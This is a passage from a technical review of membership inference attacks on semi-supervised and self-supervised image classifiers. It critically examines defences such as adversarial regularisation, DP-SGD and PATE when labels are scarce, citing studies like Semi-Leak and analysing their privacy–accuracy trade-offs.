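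In a sense the classifier overfits to its own pseudo-labels. The difference in prediction entropy between members and non-members grew along with the leakage. Developers can measure this difference without any extra labels by comparing the entropy of predictions on the unlabelled training images with that on similar images kept out of training. A small accuracy gap offers almost no reassurance here, though it offers at least a little for an ordinary classifier.

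### Labelled and unlabelled members leak differently

Attacks that work well on labelled members can fail completely on unlabelled ones. These are the AUCs of four older attacks against FlexMatch on CIFAR-100 with 500 labels:

| What the attack uses | Labelled members | Unlabelled members |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.955 | 0.370 |
| Modified entropy, which includes the true class | 0.955 | 0.341 |
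| Entropy | 0.941 | 0.894 |
| Whole prediction vector | 0.944 | 0.899 |

An AUC of 0.370 is worse than guessing, so the classifier tended to give the true class a lower probability on unlabelled members than on images it had never seen. Wrong pseudo-labels probably explain this. For example, the classifier might mistake a photograph of a seal for an otter. If it had never seen the photograph, it might give "otter" 0.60 and "seal" 0.20. If it had trained on the photograph with the pseudo-label "otter", it might give "otter" 0.99 and "seal" 0.002. An attacker who treats a high probability on "seal" as a sign of membership would then rate the photograph as less likely to be a member when it is one. FixMatch was wrong about 72% of unseen CIFAR-100 images with this many labels, so mistakes like this must have been common.

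The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. Classifiers make fewer mistakes on that dataset, and the true-class attack on FlexMatch had an overall AUC of 0.643. That is better than guessing but below the 0.726 of plain entropy. The gap attack scored 0.497.

If developers test a model trained with few labels by thresholding the correct class's probability, an attack that worked well against adversarial regularisation, unlabelled members would appear safe. Any test should report results for labelled and unlabelled members separately, because a single figure mostly describes the larger group. If only 500 of 15,000 images are labelled, the labelled members could be completely exposed with little effect on the overall AUC.

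The labelled members are so exposed partly because there are so few of them. He et al. trained for 102,400 steps with 64 labelled images per step, so each of the 500 labelled images came up about 13,000 times with its true label. Each unlabelled image came up about 3,100 times, and had no effect on the classifier whenever the confidence of its prediction fell below the threshold.

They also varied the share of unlabelled images in each batch, using FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with 500 labels:

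| Unlabelled images per labelled one | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen images | 21.0% | 26.3% | 27.3% | 27.6% | 24.7% |
| AUC, labelled members | 0.965 | 0.942 | 0.946 | 0.896 | 0.913 |
| AUC, unlabelled members | 0.565 | 0.636 | 0.779 | 0.873 | 0.909 |

A higher ratio makes the classifier see each unlabelled image more often, but doesn't change the number of unlabelled images. If the number of steps also stayed the same, each unlabelled image came up about 440 times at a ratio of 1 and about 7,000 times at a ratio of 16. Repetition is therefore a likely cause of the extra leakage. Raising the ratio from 4 to the usual 7 improved accuracy by only 0.3 points, but increased the AUC on unlabelled members from 0.779 to 0.873.

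Wider networks, which have more parameters, leaked more too:

| Relative width | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen images | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.9% | 30.5% |
| AUC, labelled members | 0.954 | 0.896 | 0.910 | 0.918 |
| AUC, unlabelled members | 0.718 | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.927 |

All the classifiers in these two tables are too inaccurate for a hospital to deploy. The CIFAR-10 result is more relevant to real deployments, because that FixMatch classifier correctly classified 86.6% of unseen images and the attack still reached 0.780.

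### Attackers who know less about the model

He and colleagues assume that the attacker has data from the same population as the target model's training data, and knows the model's training method and architecture. When they gave the shadow model a different architecture, the AUC fell from 0.880 to between 0.835 and 0.875.

Lou, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Data Privacy Examination against Semi-Supervised Learning*, assume much less. Their attacker knows only that the target is a semi-supervised classifier. They also have a different purpose, to let people check whether a company has trained on their photographs without permission.

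Their method makes six altered versions of an image and calculates two numbers for each version $i$:

$$-\ln\big(\max_c p_{i,c}\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\sum_c \bar p_c\ln p_{i,c}$$

Here $p_{i,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ for version $i$, and $\bar p_c$ is the average over all six versions. The first number, intra-entropy, is low when the prediction is confident. The second, inter-consistency, compares each prediction with the average. A neural network then combines the twelve numbers.

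The second measure depends on confidence as well as agreement. With two classes, if all six versions get exactly 0.70 and 0.30, they agree perfectly and the measure is 0.61, but it falls to 0.13 if they all get 0.97 and 0.03. Because both measures respond to confidence, the method's success doesn't show how much agreement between views adds.

Lou and colleagues tested their membership inference attack on six semi-supervised algorithms and four image datasets, and it was right more than 80% of the time in every setting. Against FixMatch, it was right 87.9% to 89.5% of the time, compared with at most 71.9% for the best of five earlier attacks. The target models' overfitting gaps were below 8 points, so the gap attack would have been right at most 54% of the time. Lou and colleagues did not compare their attack with the one from *Semi-Leak*, and the two studies used different training sets,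 so it isn't clear which attack is stronger.

The attack was somewhat less accurate when the attacker did not know the training method. Against FixMatch classifiers trained on STL-10, a dataset made for learning from unlabelled images, its accuracy was 91.9% when the shadow model also used FixMatch and 84.5% when the shadow model used a simpler pseudo-labelling method.

The data requirement is harder to dismiss. Each shadow model was trained on at least 11,000 images from the same collection as the target's data, at least 1,000 of them labelled. Few people have that many photographs, let alone labels for them. Lou and colleagues argue that a person's own data will match the target's training data if the company used it. But there is no such reason to expect a match if the company didn't use it, which is the only case where an accusation would be false.

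False positives are a serious problem even in Lou and colleagues' own tests. On CIFAR-10, the attack identified 89.0% of members, and 87.4% of the images it flagged were members when half of all the images were, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 13% of non-members. If only 1% of the images were members, only about 7% of those it flagged would be. Lou and colleagues leave attacks with low false positive rates to future work, and *Semi-Leak* reports only AUC, so neither study shows how many members an attacker could identify with confidence. Neither ran LiRA, which might do well here because it could learn that, for a particular image, a low probability on the true class is a sign of membership.

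### Whether fewer labels mean more leakage

Lou and colleagues found that classifiers trained with fewer labels leak more membership information. On CIFAR-10, reducing the labels from 4,000 to 250 raised the attack's accuracy against FixMatch from 86.1% to 89.3%. They think this is because unlabelled members leak more than labelled ones and make up more of the training data when labels are scarce.

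The change in the mix of labelled and unlabelled members seems too small to explain the whole rise. Labelled images made up about 12% of the members in one case and 1% in the other. With the same false positive rate, this change could account for the whole rise only if the share of members the attack identified were nearly 60 percentage points lower for labelled images than for unlabelled ones. He and colleagues found that labelled members were usually at least as exposed as unlabelled ones.

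The length of training is a more likely cause. Lou and colleagues adjusted how long each classifier trained so that they could compare classifiers of equal accuracy. A classifier with fewer labels presumably needs longer to reach the same accuracy, so it sees each unlabelled image more often. The same problem affects their finding that more accurate classifiers leak more, since they varied accuracy by changing the length of training.

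Without this adjustment, the pattern can reverse. For FixMatch on CIFAR-100, the AUC in *Semi-Leak* rose from 0.874 with 500 labels to 0.918 with 4,000, while accuracy rose from 27.6% to 53.0%. Collecting more labels may be worthwhile for accuracy, but it doesn't reliably reduce leakage.

### Encoders trained without labels

Another way to cope with few labels is self-supervised learning, because only the small classifier at the end needs them. Developers can train the encoder, the network that learns the features, on all their images. The most common approach, contrastive learning, makes two altered views of each image and trains the encoder to produce similar features for both views and different features for different images. An attacker can therefore look for unusually close agreement between views, much as with FixMatch.

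Aerni and colleagues adapted LiRA in this way for their two self-supervised defences, SimCLR and MoCo. For SimCLR, standard LiRA identified 5.8% of ordinary members. Comparing the classifier's outputs for two altered views raised this to 7.1%, and comparing the encoder's features directly roughly tripled the original 5.8%. Access to a network's internals seems to help an attacker very little against ordinary classifiers, but it clearly helps here. Some organisations publish their encoders or sell access to the features.

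Mislabelled canaries are useless for testing an encoder that never sees labels, so Aerni and colleagues instead planted 500 shrunken photographs, each from a different class of ImageNet, a much more varied collection. The 65.0% for MoCo and 40.6% for SimCLR in the comparison with DP-SGD come from these canaries, which may be odder than anything in most real datasets.

*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) provides independent evidence that unusual images are the ones at risk. It found that encoders memorise atypical images most, and that this memorisation makes the encoders' features more useful, even for tasks on other kinds of data. Different self-supervised methods memorised largely the same images, but there was less overlap with the images that supervised classifiers memorised. A list of the patients most exposed by a supervised classifier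 may therefore miss some whom an encoder exposes.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, compared three successive versions of MoCo on CIFAR-100. They measured the quality of the features by classifying each unseen image according to the training images with the most similar features. The attackers already knew 2,000 of the 20,000 members. The last column gives the most accurate of three attacks:

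| Network | MoCo version | Accuracy on unseen images | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 42.7% | 51.0% |
| | 2 | 52.3% | 67.4% |
| | 3 | 52.1% | 75.5% |
| ViT-Small | 1 | 41.6% | 51.8% |
| | 2 | 50.9% | 51.5% |
| | 3 | 56.2% | 78.8% |

Sun and colleagues find that better encoders leak more overall, but leakage doesn't always rise with accuracy. With ViT-Small, the second version was 9 points more accurate than the first and leaked no more. Moving from the second version to the third with ResNet-18 increased leakage by 8 points without improving accuracy. The details of the training method seem to matter as much as the quality of the features, so developers choosing between encoders should measure the leakage of each one.

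Medical encoders may be riskier, because a hospital often has many recordings from few patients. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on heart recordings from five datasets. Their attacker averages the features of a person's recordings and measures how close the average is to the features of known members. For the contrastive encoders, this separated members from non-members perfectly on two small datasets, with an AUC of 1.000. On the largest dataset, the AUC was between 0.52 and 0.69, depending on the encoder.

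The perfect scores are weak evidence that the encoders memorised anyone. All the non-members came from other datasets, which used different recording equipment, so the attacker may have recognised the equipment. An encoder that had never seen any of these patients might have separated the datasets just as well. Each test on the two small datasets also seems to have included only about seven members, because every true positive rate for this attack on them is a multiple of one-seventh. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the difference between datasets and argue that revealing which hospital contributed data is a privacy risk in itself. But a hospital would need to keep some of its own patients out of training and use them as the non-members to find out whether an encoder exposes individual patients.

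## Why both defences are harder to apply with few labels

Researchers designed both defences for fully labelled training sets. Adversarial regularisation uses the labels to train its simulated attacker. DP-SGD needs many records so that their combined signal outweighs the noise it adds. Nobody seems to have published a test of adversarial regularisation on a semi-supervised classifier, and the few such tests of DP-SGD have serious faults. The argument that few labels cause trouble is therefore based mostly on how the two methods work, with some support from measurements in similar settings.

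### An attacker that needs labels

The simulated attacker that Nasr and colleagues built takes each record's label as an input, and an unlabelled chest X-ray has none. Developers could exclude unlabelled records from the penalty, but in the *Semi-Leak* experiments with 500 labels, that would leave 14,500 of the 15,000 members unprotected.

Developers could fill in the missing labels with pseudo-labels, but this gives the attacker a false clue. A member's pseudo-label is the classifier's own top class, so the two always match. A reference record's true label matches the top class only when the classifier is right, which for FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with 500 labels was 27.6% of the time. An attacker that checked only for a match would do best to output a membership probability of $1/(1+0.276)$, or 0.78, when it found one, and 0 when it didn't. Its apparent strength would come from how the developers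 filled in the labels, not from anything the classifier had memorised. The penalty would then push the classifier to disagree with its own pseudo-labels. Giving the reference records pseudo-labels as well removes the false clue, but then the label input adds no information beyond what is in the prediction vector.

A labelled reference set also takes labels away from training. With 500 labels and 100 classes, each class has five labels, and setting half aside leaves two or three for training. Even 1,000 reference records gave clearly weaker protection on Purchase100 than larger sets did. Nasr and colleagues' attacker has roughly 800,000 parameters. If it trained on 250 members and 250 reference records, it could easily learn peculiarities of those records that generalise poorly to others.

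The classifier also loses accuracy with fewer labels. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues measured 89.6% for FixMatch with 1,000 labels and 86.6% with 500. A developer who had 1,000 labels and reserved half of them could therefore expect to lose about three percentage points before the penalty had any effect.

With very few labels, accuracy depends heavily on which ones remain. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with one labelled image per class, and accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 85.3%, depending mainly on the images chosen. Median accuracy was 78% when they picked highly typical images, but the classifier did no better than guessing when they picked outliers.

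### Signals that work for only one group

If the developers accepted these drawbacks and trained the attacker on labelled members alone, it would probably learn to treat a high probability on the true class as a sign of membership. In *Semi-Leak*, that signal had an AUC of 0.955 on FlexMatch's labelled members but only 0.370 on its unlabelled ones. Even if the developers had the missing labels and applied the same attacker to every record, it would tend to score unlabelled members below non-members, so the penalty would be lowest for many of the records that most need it.

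The simulated attacker also receives only one prediction per record, whereas the *Semi-Leak* attack uses the agreement between predictions on altered copies of an image. A penalty based on a single prediction does not directly penalise that agreement.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured a similar weakness with fully labelled data. They tuned adversarial regularisation until an attack on the prediction vector came within 3 points of random guessing. Their label-only attacks still did much better, because the defence had barely narrowed the overfitting gap. But the defence kept those attacks within 3 points of the gap attack, so it had hidden some evidence that the simulated attacker had no access to. It might also partly hide agreement between views, but nobody has checked.

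### Opposite demands on confidence

*Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023), the paper that introduced HAMP, argues that the main membership attacks all detect overconfident predictions on training records, each using a different measure. Adversarial regularisation counters this by spreading members' probabilities over more classes. But FixMatch needs the probability concentrated in one class, because it ignores an unlabelled image until the model gives one class a probability of at least 0.95.

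In ordinary training, the label limits how far the penalty can lower a prediction. In the worked example with $\lambda$ at 1, the immunotherapy patient's prediction stayed confident because lowering it would have increased the loss by more than it reduced the penalty. When the classifier's confidence on an unlabelled image falls below 0.95, the image has no pseudo-label and so adds no loss, but the penalty still applies. Confidence on that image can then rise again only through what the classifier learns from other images.

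Developers could lower the cutoff to keep more images in training, but the pseudo-labels would be less accurate. Sohn and colleagues found that a low cutoff reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, while raising it to 0.97 or 0.99 did little harm.

The conflict may be worse on some datasets than others. A perfectly trained attacker penalises only differences between members and non-members, so the classifier can make confident predictions on members if it also makes them on unseen records. On an easy task, most unseen images may well exceed 0.95 confidence, which would make the two aims fairly compatible. The conflict should be worst early in training and on hard tasks, when the classifier has low confidence on anything it hasn't memorised. No experiment has measured the size of the effect.

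### A simulated attacker without labels

The obvious way to adapt adversarial regularisation to few labels is to drop the label from the attacker's input and use unlabelled records as the reference set. The attacker becomes $h(f(x))$ and can train on both labelled and unlabelled members.

This would keep the reference set from using up scarce labels. If a reference set a quarter the size of the training set is enough, as it roughly was on Purchase100, a developer with 15,000 training images would need 3,750 unlabelled images. A hospital with a large archive could probably spare them.

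It should also give the attacker a signal that works for both groups. In the FlexMatch test, plain entropy, which ignores the label, worked well against both labelled and unlabelled members. An attacker without labels therefore has a strong signal to learn from, at least until the classifier adapts to it.

The labelled members would remain exposed to anyone who knows their labels. If the CIFAR-100 classifier gets all 500 labelled images right and 27.6% of unseen ones, the gap attack would be right about 86% of the time on equal numbers of labelled members and non-members. Making the classifier equally confident on both groups would not change this, because an attacker without labels can't tell whether a confident answer is correct.

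The reference records may also differ from the labelled ones. If doctors labelled only the X-rays that looked suspicious, the labelled members would differ from a random sample of the archive even before training. The attacker could then learn to recognise suspicious X-rays instead of traces of training, much as it could with reference records from another hospital. Drawing the reference set from other suspicious X-rays would help, but someone would first have to identify them.

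Agreement between views is easy to add to the attacker's inputs. FixMatch already computes a light and a heavy view of each unlabelled image, so the attacker could take the predictions on both, with the same two views of each reference record for comparison. But FixMatch's loss rewards agreement between those views on members, while the penalty would now penalise any agreement beyond what unseen images show. This would add a second conflict to the existing one over confidence. Adding agreement seems worth trying where the classifier already handles unseen images well, but much less promising where there are too few labels for it to do so.

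### The noise that 500 labels require

DP-SGD needs neither a reference set nor labels for every record. In plain FixMatch, an unlabelled image's gradient depends only on that image and the current parameters, so developers can clip it and add noise in the usual way, provided the network doesn't mix records. DP-SGD is harder to apply with few labels because of the amount of noise.

By the planning formula, each coordinate of the averaged gradient needs noise of about $C\sqrt T/(N\mu)$. He and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifiers for 102,400 steps. To protect 500 labelled images with a μ of 1 over that many steps, the labelled part of the gradient would need noise of

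$$\frac{C\sqrt{102{,}400}}{500}=\frac{320\,C}{500}=0.64\,C$$

This is 640 times the figure of 0.001C for 50,000 labelled images and 2,500 steps. The FixMatch network for CIFAR-10 has 1.5 million parameters, and across all of them the noise vector would be about 780 times as long as the longest averaged gradient that the labelled images could produce.

Two changes look as if they should help, which are to let all 15,000 images share one budget and to train for fewer steps. With μ still at 1, the formula gives:

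| Images sharing the budget | Steps | Noise per coordinate | Noise divided by the longest gradient the true labels can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000, all labelled | 2,500 | 0.001C | 0.001 |
| 500, all labelled | 102,400 | 0.64C | 0.64 |
| 500, all labelled | 2,500 | 0.10C | 0.10 |
| 15,000, of which 500 labelled | 102,400 | 0.021C | 0.64 |
| 15,000, of which 500 labelled | 2,500 | 0.0033C | 0.10 |

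Sharing the budget makes the noise 30 times smaller, but it requires drawing labelled and unlabelled images at the same rate and weighting them equally, so only one image in 30 carries a true label. The labels' share of the averaged gradient falls by the same factor as the noise, so their information is as hard to detect as before. Sharing helps only with what the classifier learns from pseudo-labels, which are of little use until it has learned something from the true labels.

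The problem is worse early in training than it appears from the table. Most unlabelled images then fall below FixMatch's confidence cutoff and contribute nothing to the loss, but the noise added for differential privacy stays at full strength.

Cutting the run to 2,500 steps reduces the noise per step by a factor of 6.4, but it helps less than this factor suggests, because noise from different steps tends to cancel and a shorter run has fewer steps over which that can happen. If every step pushed the parameters in the same direction with a gradient of full length $C$, the signal after $T$ steps would add up to $TC$. The total noise in each coordinate would be $\sqrt T$ times the noise in one step, or $TC/(N\mu)$. The ratio of noise to signal would then be $1/(N\mu)$, regardless of the number of steps.

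By this measure, 500 labels are 100 times worse than 50,000, not 640 times. With 1.5 million parameters, the accumulated noise would be about 2.4 times as long as the accumulated signal for 500 labels, and 0.024 times as long for 50,000. Real gradients change direction and are often shorter than $C$, so the true ratio would be higher in both cases. A looser privacy budget reduces the noise only in proportion to μ, so raising μ from 1 to 2 (ε from 4.4 to 10) halves it.

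### What privacy costs with few labels

The closest measurements come from classifiers trained only on labelled images. Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, took networks pretrained on a large public collection and adapted them to small private datasets with DP-SGD.

With ten or fewer images per class, differentially private classifiers had poor accuracy at every privacy level described. To match a non-private classifier trained on five or ten images per class, a private one needed 4 to 8 times as many images at an ε of 8, and 20 to 35 times as many at an ε of 1. For CIFAR-100 with five labels per class, an ε of 1 would mean raising the total from 500 labels to between 10,000 and 17,500.

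The result also depended on how much the private images resembled the public ones. With 100 images per class, the best private classifier exceeded 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 1, but reached just over 20% on photographs of house numbers at an ε of 2. Using UDA and no privacy protection, He and colleagues reached 95.3% on the same kind of photographs with only 500 labels. The studies used different networks and methods, but the gap gives some idea of how much a developer might gain if private training could make good use of unlabelled images.

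Classifiers trained on few labels also need protection more than most. When Tobaben and colleagues trained a new last layer on ten images per class from CIFAR-100 without privacy, LiRA identified 82.2% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. When they used differential privacy with an ε of 2 and a slightly different set of trainable parameters, LiRA identified 0.3% at the same false positive rate.

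These ε values make the privacy guarantees look somewhat stronger than they are. Tobaben and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings for each classifier and did not count the privacy loss from tuning. They also set δ to the conventional upper limit of 1 divided by the number of training images. For 100 images, δ is 0.01, which is very loose.

### How noise and wrong pseudo-labels reinforce each other

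In ordinary private training, noise can move the parameters in a bad direction but cannot change the labels, so later steps can correct the error. In FixMatch, the classifier produces most of its own labels. Suppose that after a few noisy updates it gives a healthy patient's X-ray a 0.97 probability of pneumonia. Because this is above the confidence cutoff, FixMatch accepts "pneumonia" as the pseudo-label and trains on it, which makes the same mistake more likely on similar X-rays. More of those X-rays then pass the cutoff with the wrong label.

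The confidence cutoff keeps out wrong labels only if confident predictions are usually correct. Large random changes to a network's parameters can make its predictions more extreme without making them more accurate, so the cutoff could let through many wrong labels. Clipping doesn't remove them either, because it limits the length of a gradient regardless of whether the label is correct.

Nobody has measured this loop under DP-SGD, but FixMatch is known to be fragile even without privacy noise. When Sohn and colleagues produced the pseudo-labels from heavily rather than lightly altered images, training diverged early on. When they used light alterations for both views, accuracy peaked at 45% and then gradually collapsed to 12%.

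*A Practical Recipe for Semi-Supervised Federated ASR* (Bae, Aldeneh and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from speech recognition. It studied federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send only updates to a central server. The devices used a model to transcribe their unlabelled recordings, while the server held a small labelled set. Errors in the transcripts built up from round to round until training diverged, unless the server kept training on its labelled data. The server's corrective updates also had to be steady, because strong alterations to the labelled recordings made training diverge and small batches left the model with a much higher error rate.

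This suggests that DP-SGD may work poorly here, because it would add the most noise to the labelled updates that keep pseudo-labelling accurate. The evidence is indirect, though, because errors can build up over a long transcript, whereas an image classifier predicts only one label per image.

### Images that affect one another

DP-SGD's guarantee fails if one record can change another's gradient, which can happen in several ways in semi-supervised methods. One is through batch normalisation, which the Wide ResNets used by FixMatch normally contain and developers would have to replace. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (2022) replaced it with group normalisation to train a similar network privately, but on fully labelled data, so it is unclear whether FixMatch would work equally well after the change.

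FlexMatch sets a confidence cutoff for each class according to how many unlabelled images the classifier already confidently assigns to that class. Adding one patient's X-ray could therefore change the cutoff applied to other patients' X-rays. A developer could add noise to the counts and account for this in the privacy budget, or use FixMatch's fixed cutoff instead.

Another popular addition, distribution alignment, adjusts predictions so that each class appears about as often as it does among the labelled records. This also relies on statistics from many records. Adding it to FixMatch cut the error rate on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels from about 49% to 40%, so leaving it out can make a model noticeably less accurate.

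FixMatch also puts its labelled images into the unlabelled pool, with their labels removed, so the same patient can appear twice in one training step. If the developers clip each appearance separately, that patient can contribute up to $2C$, so the stated privacy guarantee is too strong. They should either add the two gradients before clipping or remove labelled images from the unlabelled pool.

Even with all of this fixed, a single ε may describe the protection badly. In the setting with 500 labels, each labelled image appears in about 12.8% of steps and each unlabelled image in 3.1%. With the same clipping norm and noise for both groups, μ would be about four times as large for a labelled patient as for an unlabelled one. FixMatch also gives each labelled image seven times the weight of an unlabelled one, and keeping those weights would raise the ratio to 29.

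Developers could publish the weaker figure for everyone, but they would then add far more noise than the unlabelled patients need. Separate budgets would describe the protection more accurately and let a hospital decide which group needs more protection, for example if doctors labelled only patients they suspected of having a serious disease. *Learning Privately with Labeled and Unlabeled Examples* (2014) counts the two kinds of example separately when analysing how much data a private learner needs, but it applies one guarantee to the whole dataset and studies idealised learning problems, not neural networks.

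### The DP-SGD test in *Semi-Leak*

He et al. ran the most direct test of DP-SGD on a semi-supervised classifier, using FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with 4,000 labels. DP-SGD reduced the attack's AUC from 0.918 to 0.598, the lowest of any defence they tried, but it also reduced accuracy from 53.0% to 3.4%. They called that loss unacceptable and preferred early stopping as a defence. They noted that earlier studies had also found that DP-SGD sacrifices a lot of accuracy for a good privacy guarantee.

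However, this classifier had no good privacy guarantee, because its noise multiplier was only 0.00001. An image with a full-length gradient would move the noisy sum by 100,000 standard deviations, and using that image once gives an ε of about 5 billion. Giving the labelled images a μ of 1 would have required a noise multiplier of about 5, which is half a million times as large.

So little noise is very unlikely to have caused the loss of accuracy. For a network with 1.5 million parameters, the noise vector would be about 1% as long as one image's clipped gradient. Aerni and colleagues used a noise multiplier more than 300 times as large for their least private DP-SGD model, which still reached 91.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with full labels.

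Something else in the private version of the training must have gone wrong, and there are several candidates:

- **Clipping.** He and colleagues clipped gradients to a length of 1. This weakens images with long gradients compared with the rest, and may have upset the balance between true labels and pseudo-labels.
- **Normalisation.** They used Opacus, which does not accept batch normalisation, so they presumably replaced or removed it. They don't say which, and either change may have made the network harder to train.
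- **Learning rate.** FixMatch normally uses 0.03, while De and colleagues used rates of up to 4 with the same clipping norm. If He and colleagues kept 0.03, each clipped update may have been too small.
- **The software.** FixMatch's loss is the sum of two averages over batches of different sizes. Code written for one average over one batch could easily give the two parts the wrong weights.

The learning rate is probably not the whole explanation. Even without momentum, clipped gradients could move the parameters a total distance of about 2,000 over 102,400 steps, with the rate gradually falling from 0.03. A run of 2,500 steps at a rate of 4 could move them 10,000. This fivefold difference seems too small to leave a classifier at 3.4%.

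He and colleagues could have separated these causes with a few more runs, training first with clipping but no noise, then with the new normalisation but no clipping, and trying several learning rates in each case. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) observes that the reproducibility of private machine learning has had little attention, which is another reason not to rely on a single configuration.

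The lower AUC isn't good evidence of protection either. A classifier that has learned almost nothing has little to leak, and an attack on an untrained one would have an AUC of about 0.5. He and colleagues found that leakage rose sharply only late in ordinary FixMatch training. An attack on an undefended classifier stopped at 3.4% accuracy might therefore have had an AUC below 0.598, in which case DP-SGD, as they ran it, did worse than no defence at equal accuracy. Their test shows that this set-up failed, but it gives very little evidence of how a properly tuned DP-SGD would do, with or without a useful guarantee.

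### Other tests that come close

In *Private Semi-Supervised Federated Learning*, Fan, Hu and Huang (2022) report a much smaller loss of accuracy. In their system, a few participants have labelled images and the rest have only unlabelled ones. All of them help train a classifier and a generator that produces blended images. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10 and eight participants, adding privacy protection lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 63.4%.

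Fan and colleagues add noise only to the generator's updates on labelled data. The classifier trains on the same labelled images without noise, so nothing limits what it can reveal about them. Their proof covers only the generator, and even there it seems to have a gap. The generator later trains on unlabelled data with the help of the classifier and a third network. Both have learned from the labelled images without noise, so information about those images can reach the generator through them. Fan and colleagues mention privacy budgets (ε) of 4, 8 and 16 as examples but don't say which ε produced the accuracy figures, and they ran no membership attack. Their result therefore can't show that private training with few labels loses little accuracy.

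Semi-supervised defences also exist for network data, such as papers linked by citations. In *Graph Transductive Defense*, Niu, Pan and colleagues (2024) study the case where the model sees every paper during training and the defence must hide which papers had labels. They train on the labelled papers first, then on the others with pseudo-labels, so that both groups go through the same process. They also make the training labels less certain once the loss is low.

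Niu and colleagues report that their defence lowered the attack's AUC by more than adding noise to the model's outputs did, but some of their AUCs are well below 0.5. For one model on the CiteSeer dataset, the AUC was 0.379 with their defence and 0.519 with output noise. An attacker who reversed every answer would get 0.621 against their defence, so on that dataset it may have leaked more than output noise did. They compared it mainly with output noise and with training a second model on the first one's predictions, and neither comparison shows how adversarial regularisation or DP-SGD would perform. The defence also cannot hide whether a record was used at all, because it uses every record.

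*Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) combines FixMatch with differential privacy, but its guarantee comes from noisy votes among many models instead of from DP-SGD. That guarantee covers only the labels, so an attacker could still find out whether an image was in the training data.

As recently as September 2026, Bae and colleagues left privacy noise out of their speech experiments because they feared that clipping and noise would undo the steady labelled updates their method depends on. They left studying differential privacy and pseudo-labelling together to future work.

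## Options when labels are scarce

Many of the difficulties with few labels come from training one classifier on labelled and unlabelled records together while trying to protect every record. Some projects need to protect only part of their data. A hospital may need to protect its own labelled X-rays but be able to download unlabelled ones from a public research collection. In another study, everybody may know who took part, and only the diagnoses are secret. The right method depends mostly on which data the developers have to protect.

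### Private labelled records and public unlabelled ones

PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, suits the hospital with a public collection to draw on. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, set it out as follows:

1. Split the private labelled records into separate parts, and train one classifier, a "teacher", on each part.
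2. Show every teacher the same unlabelled public record, and count the votes for each class.
3. Add random noise to each count, and reveal only the class with the highest noisy count.
4. Repeat this for a limited number of public records.
5. Train a "student" on those answers and the rest of the public records, using semi-supervised learning.
6. Release the student and keep the teachers secret.

The teachers have to stay secret because they were trained on private data without any protection. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) explains that the vote protects people only from someone who sees its results, not from someone who can inspect the teachers. The student's training draws on the private data only through the noisy answers, so its parameters can be public.

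A patient's record can change at most one teacher's vote on each question. If the hospital gives all of a patient's records to the same teacher, the privacy guarantee covers those records together, which is hard to achieve with DP-SGD.

Suppose 250 teachers vote on whether a public X-ray shows pneumonia. Papernot and colleagues used Laplace noise with a scale of 20, which moves each count by 20 votes on average. The table shows how much one teacher's vote matters:

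| Votes for pneumonia and against | Chance that the answer is "pneumonia" | The same chance if one teacher switches to "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 50 | 99.87% | 99.86% |
| 130 to 120 | 62.1% | 59.8% |

When most teachers agree, the answer is almost certain whatever any one teacher does, so it reveals almost nothing about any patient, though it reveals more when the vote is close.

Each vote has an ε of at most 0.1. For 100 votes, a general bound gives a total ε of 5.8, and an analysis that takes account of how strongly the teachers agreed lowers this to 2.04. (That lower figure depends on the private data, so publishing it exactly leaks a little too. Papernot and colleagues ignored this in their reported results.)

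Unlabelled data helps privacy here, because a student that learns well from unlabelled records needs fewer labels from the noisy votes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the student had 9,000 public images, and only 100 of them were labelled by vote. Labelling all 9,000 this way would have raised the general bound from 5.8 to about 136. The student reached 98.0% accuracy, although the noisy votes were right 93.2% of the time.

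Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, switched to Gaussian noise and let the teachers decline to answer. Before each answer, a noisy check tests whether the leading class has enough votes. Close votes cost the most privacy and are the most likely to be wrong, so skipping them improves both privacy and accuracy. They also tried the method on a collection of printed symbols with 150 classes:

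| Data | Version | Answers used | ε | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2016 | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| | 2018 | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | |
| House numbers | 2016 | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| | 2018 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | |
| Printed symbols | 2018 | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

However, PATE only helps when the scarce labels are the public ones, since it needs plenty of private labels. The symbol classifier used 5,000 teachers with about 13,000 labelled images each. A hospital with 500 labelled X-rays could give 250 teachers only two each. With ten teachers, each would get 50, but noise with a scale of 20 would overwhelm their ten votes.

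This approach can perform badly, as it did in a later test on CIFAR-10. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2019), in *Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer*, split 25,000 labelled images among 25 teacher models. The student model reached only 60.3% accuracy, with an ε of about 1,794. When they kept ε below 10, the teachers answered hardly any queries.

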